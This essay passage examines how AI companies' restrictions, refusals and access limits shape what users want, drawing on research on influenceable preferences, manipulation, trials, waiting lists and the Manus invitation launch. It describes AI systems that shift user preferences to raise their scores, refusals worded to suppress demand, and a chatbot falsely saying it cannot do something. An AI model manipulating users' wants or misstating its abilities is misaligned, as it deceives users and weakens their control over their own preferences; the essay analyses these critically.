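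Planning further ahead can also make matters worse when preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one counts as −100 by his present tastes, but it changes those tastes so that each further one counts as +100. After three, the total is +100. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his tastes at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore change his tastes.

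A system that controls access could have a similar incentive. If it scores better when users are less frustrated, and a firm refusal makes them want the videos less, it can raise its score by making refusals sound firm, even if nobody designed it to do so.

### Three ways to measure the want

A company could try to avoid the problem by measuring what people want before it restricts the option, after they have tried it, or under several access rules. The results for the video example follow.

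| When the company measures | Result | If videos cost 4 | If videos cost 6 | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any restriction | 5 | Provide | Refuse | The earlier taste is still the right guide |
| After a trial | 5, if the trial changes nothing | Provide | Refuse | Trying something reveals a taste and doesn't create one |
| Under all three access rules | 5, 7 and 3 | No agreement | No agreement | Only a unanimous result is safe |

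Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Three of the rules correspond roughly to these methods.

Measuring preferences before a restriction resembles their rule of serving a person's initial preferences. It keeps the restriction from affecting the measurement, but it can also lock people into those preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns its aims from a man who at first approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, it may keep encouraging them after he would have begun to question them. The rule also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In an example they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wish would still push him into that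 life.

It is often impossible to measure what users wanted before a restriction, too. Many users join after a limit is in place, and nobody has a settled opinion of an ability that no earlier system had. Any early measurement will also be noisy. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked people in several sessions over up to two weeks which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answer to an identical question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Choosing a patient is very different from wanting a video, but the finding suggests that some users will change their minds after a restriction for reasons unrelated to it. A company would therefore need to compare restricted users with users who kept their access over the same period.

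The company would probably also learn more by asking users about the videos than by asking how much they value creativity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen and Zheng, 2026) compared what people said they wanted from AI answers with the answers they rated highly. People's general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written requests for shorter or longer answers did, even when made in earlier conversations.

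A trial suits people who don't know what they are missing, as seems to have been true of the Beijing students. Elster recommended a similar policy of experiments for whole societies, so that people could learn about new ways of life without committing to them. He also warned that people who grew up in the countryside every second year would choose between town and country with more information, though "they would have less substance as persons". That worry is minor for a two-week trial of a video tool, though it is serious for an upbringing.

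*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models how consumers learn their own tastes and how a provider can obstruct that learning. In the model, a consumer has fixed tastes that she doesn't know. Each time she tries something, she compares her satisfaction with what she expected and revises her estimates. She learns fastest if she tries one thing at a time. But suppose she overrates videos by 1 point and underrates a faster chatbot by 1 point, and the provider offers them only as a package. The errors cancel, so the package is exactly as good as she expected and she learns nothing about either. A trial inside a premium subscription could easily have this flaw.

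The assumption of fixed tastes may also fail. A user may grow attached to the videos after a month of using them, which would count in Della Lena and colleagues' model as discovering a taste the user had all along. A trial with an end date is also a kind of restriction, so a user surveyed on the last day may report something closer to 7 than to 5.

Relying on people's verdict after the event has a more general weakness, which Carroll and colleagues describe as carte blanche for influence. A system can do well by changing people until they approve of what it did. Some evidence suggests that people reward influence they might not want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common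 type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in separate data from users who had rated their conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues accept that this may reflect a real wish to defer to the system, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

Measuring preferences under several access rules avoids having to choose one as the true preference. Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI system should act only if the person would not object under any preference they might come to have. In the example, all the preferences support providing the videos if they cost 2 and refusing them if they cost 8. At any cost between 3 and 7 the preferences conflict, so the system should do nothing.

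The rule's recommendation then depends on what counts as doing nothing. Doing nothing means withholding the videos if the company has always withheld them, but leaving them available if they already are, even when the cost and the users are the same. The rule therefore protects existing restrictions and existing freedoms equally. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that it would often recommend inaction, which is of little use in a system that people want to do things for them.

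Kanwal and Tran suggest limits on influence instead. A system should try to improve people's lives, but only in ways that don't shift their preferences or beliefs too far, don't set their short-term wants against their deeper values, and leave them content with the whole course of events when they look back. The last condition is a poor safeguard against sour grapes, because a user who has come to value the videos at 3 will approve of having gone without them. The limit on how far preferences may shift works better. If the company may move them by at most 1 point, neither way of refusing in the example is acceptable, and the company has to find a way that changes wants less. Kanwal and Tran offer an outline but no tested method, and somebody would still have to set the limit.

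### Telling people that a limit is final

Even a company that can't measure well what users want has to tell them about its limits. If it will never offer the videos, saying so lets people make other plans, and the experiments on finality suggest that it may also spare them some frustration. That relief is fine when it follows from an accurate statement, but there is a problem if the company makes the statement or the limit firm in order to stop people wanting the videos.

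Isaiah Berlin raised this problem about political freedom. If freedom meant only being able to do what one wants, a ruler could free people by conditioning them out of the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster agrees that this would be manipulation and that the resulting wants are not fully autonomous. He says the deliberate manipulation of wants "can be condemned out of hand" for that reason, and possibly also for its effects on welfare.

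Following the historian Paul Veyne, Elster also argued that rulers can bring about useful contentment in their subjects only if they aren't trying to. This is less reassuring when a company can test twenty wordings of a refusal on millions of users and keep the one that brings the fewest complaints. The company doesn't need to understand why that wording works, and users will never see the other nineteen.

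If an automated process finds the wording, there may be no manipulator in Elster's sense, since nobody set out to change what users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One advantage of limiting the size of the influence is that the limit applies whether or not anybody intended the result.

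A company can test its description of a limit by asking whether it would use the same wording if the wording had no effect on demand. "We have no plans to offer this" passes if it is true. It fails if a review is due next month and the company would rather users didn't ask about it. A chatbot also fails if it says it can't do something when its makers have told it not to, because users who believe this are less likely to ask the company to change the rule.

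Limits that users choose for themselves are different. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Elster calls this precommitment and isn't troubled by it, because the preference causes the restriction. But he adds that the restriction may then start to shape the preference. After a year without fast food, Alice may no longer know whether she would want it. The assistant could therefore reasonably ask her from time to time, when she isn't hungry, whether she still wants the rule.

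### Reasons, alternatives and warnings

Limits on what users can do may provoke resistance as well as resignation. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites evidence that people react badly when an AI system seems to threaten their autonomy. Explaining the reasons for a limit may help a little. It also lets a user see whether the limit makes sense in her case and argue if it doesn't, but only if the reasons given are the real ones. Some real reasons also make the restricted option more attractive, as Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview may have done.

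Offering an alternative gives people something to choose, and in the study of skin cancer messages a second option reduced reactance. But an alternative can also hide what people want. Suppose the chatbot refuses to make a video and offers a set of pictures, and 80 per cent of users accept. Those users have shown only that they prefer pictures to nothing, which the company could mistake for satisfaction. The company should record what users first asked for.

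A warning before withdrawal lets people save their work and look for a replacement. It doesn't prevent protest, since the campaign for GPT-4o resumed when OpenAI announced the model's retirement. People may even want the option most during the notice period, because the company could still change its mind. A company that wants to know how much users value a model should ask them before it announces anything, because a survey during the notice period would also measure the effect of the announcement.

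### Scarcity as advertising

Companies may also be tempted to make people want a product more by limiting access to it through invitations or a waiting list. In March 2025 a Chinese start-up launched Manus, an AI agent that people could use only with an invitation code. According to KrASIA's *The next DeepSeek*, its website crashed under the traffic and resellers reportedly asked as much as 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for a code, though only a handful of people had used the product.

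Scarcity alone can explain the price, without any forbidden-fruit effect. Suppose ten people would pay $7,000 for a code and a thousand would pay $20. If there are a thousand codes, they will sell for about $20, and if there are five, for about $7,000, though nobody wants one any more than before. Influencers with early access had also praised the agent, so buyers may have believed it was very good. The response was lukewarm outside China, where the website and video were in fluent English, so invitations evidently don't create a craze by themselves.

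The case also does not prove that the company meant to create a scarcity effect. In *China's latest AI agent Manus captures global attention following DeepSeek buzz*, an employee told the Global Times that the company had no part in selling codes and had limited access because it did not have enough servers. That is plausible for a small company with a sudden success, but a company using scarcity as advertising would presumably say the same.

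Waiting also seems to reduce demand. Speedrun's *The Growth Meta*, a newsletter article for start-ups, quotes figures from 2022 on what share of people on waiting lists become paying customers. The average was about 20 per cent when companies admitted people within a month, and below 10 per cent when they took more than three months. People may lose interest or find something else while they wait, or companies with long delays may have worse products. Either way, the figures give little support to the idea that waiting makes people keener. The article recommends waiting lists mainly as a way to find out who is serious about buying.

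If artificial scarcity does work, it can harm the people it works on. The user in the earlier example values videos at 7 while she can't have them and at 5 once she can. If a company first withholds them and then sells her access for 6.5, she buys willingly and ends up 1.5 worse off. Her consent is a poor defence, because the company created the desire that led her to give it. A company that is really short of servers can avoid this accusation by saying so and estimating how long the wait will be.

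### Limits that protect other people

For many limits, the user's wants matter less than this discussion has assumed. If a chatbot refuses to help someone break into a hospital's computers, it makes no difference whether he values the help at 3 or 7, because the harm to patients is far greater than either. In the video example, the user's changing wants affected the decision only because the downside fell between those two figures.

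In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) deny that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. They propose that a system should meet standards suited to its social role, as a doctor or a librarian does, and that everyone it affects should help agree on those standards. On this view, a user who craves a forbidden answer has no better claim to it than one who has stopped caring, and a company doesn't have to work out which preference is authentic before it refuses.

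This is a strong argument for limits with a serious purpose. It is weaker when a company restricts a feature to save money or avoid embarrassment and calls the restriction a safety measure. The argument also depends on people agreeing on the standards, and those who have lived with a limit for years may accept it because they have adapted to it. That is a reason to judge protective limits by evidence of harm rather than by whether users like or resent them.

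Such evidence is hard to get, because a company can't release a dangerous ability to the public as an experiment. It can let a few trusted organisations try it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but they will learn more about what the system can do than about what the public would do with it. Complaints are easier to collect, but they may mislead. If tentative limits make people want things more and firm ones make them give up, most complaints will be about limits the company already calls provisional. A company that relaxed its rules in order of complaints would start with those and might never reach an old, firm rule that protects nobody.
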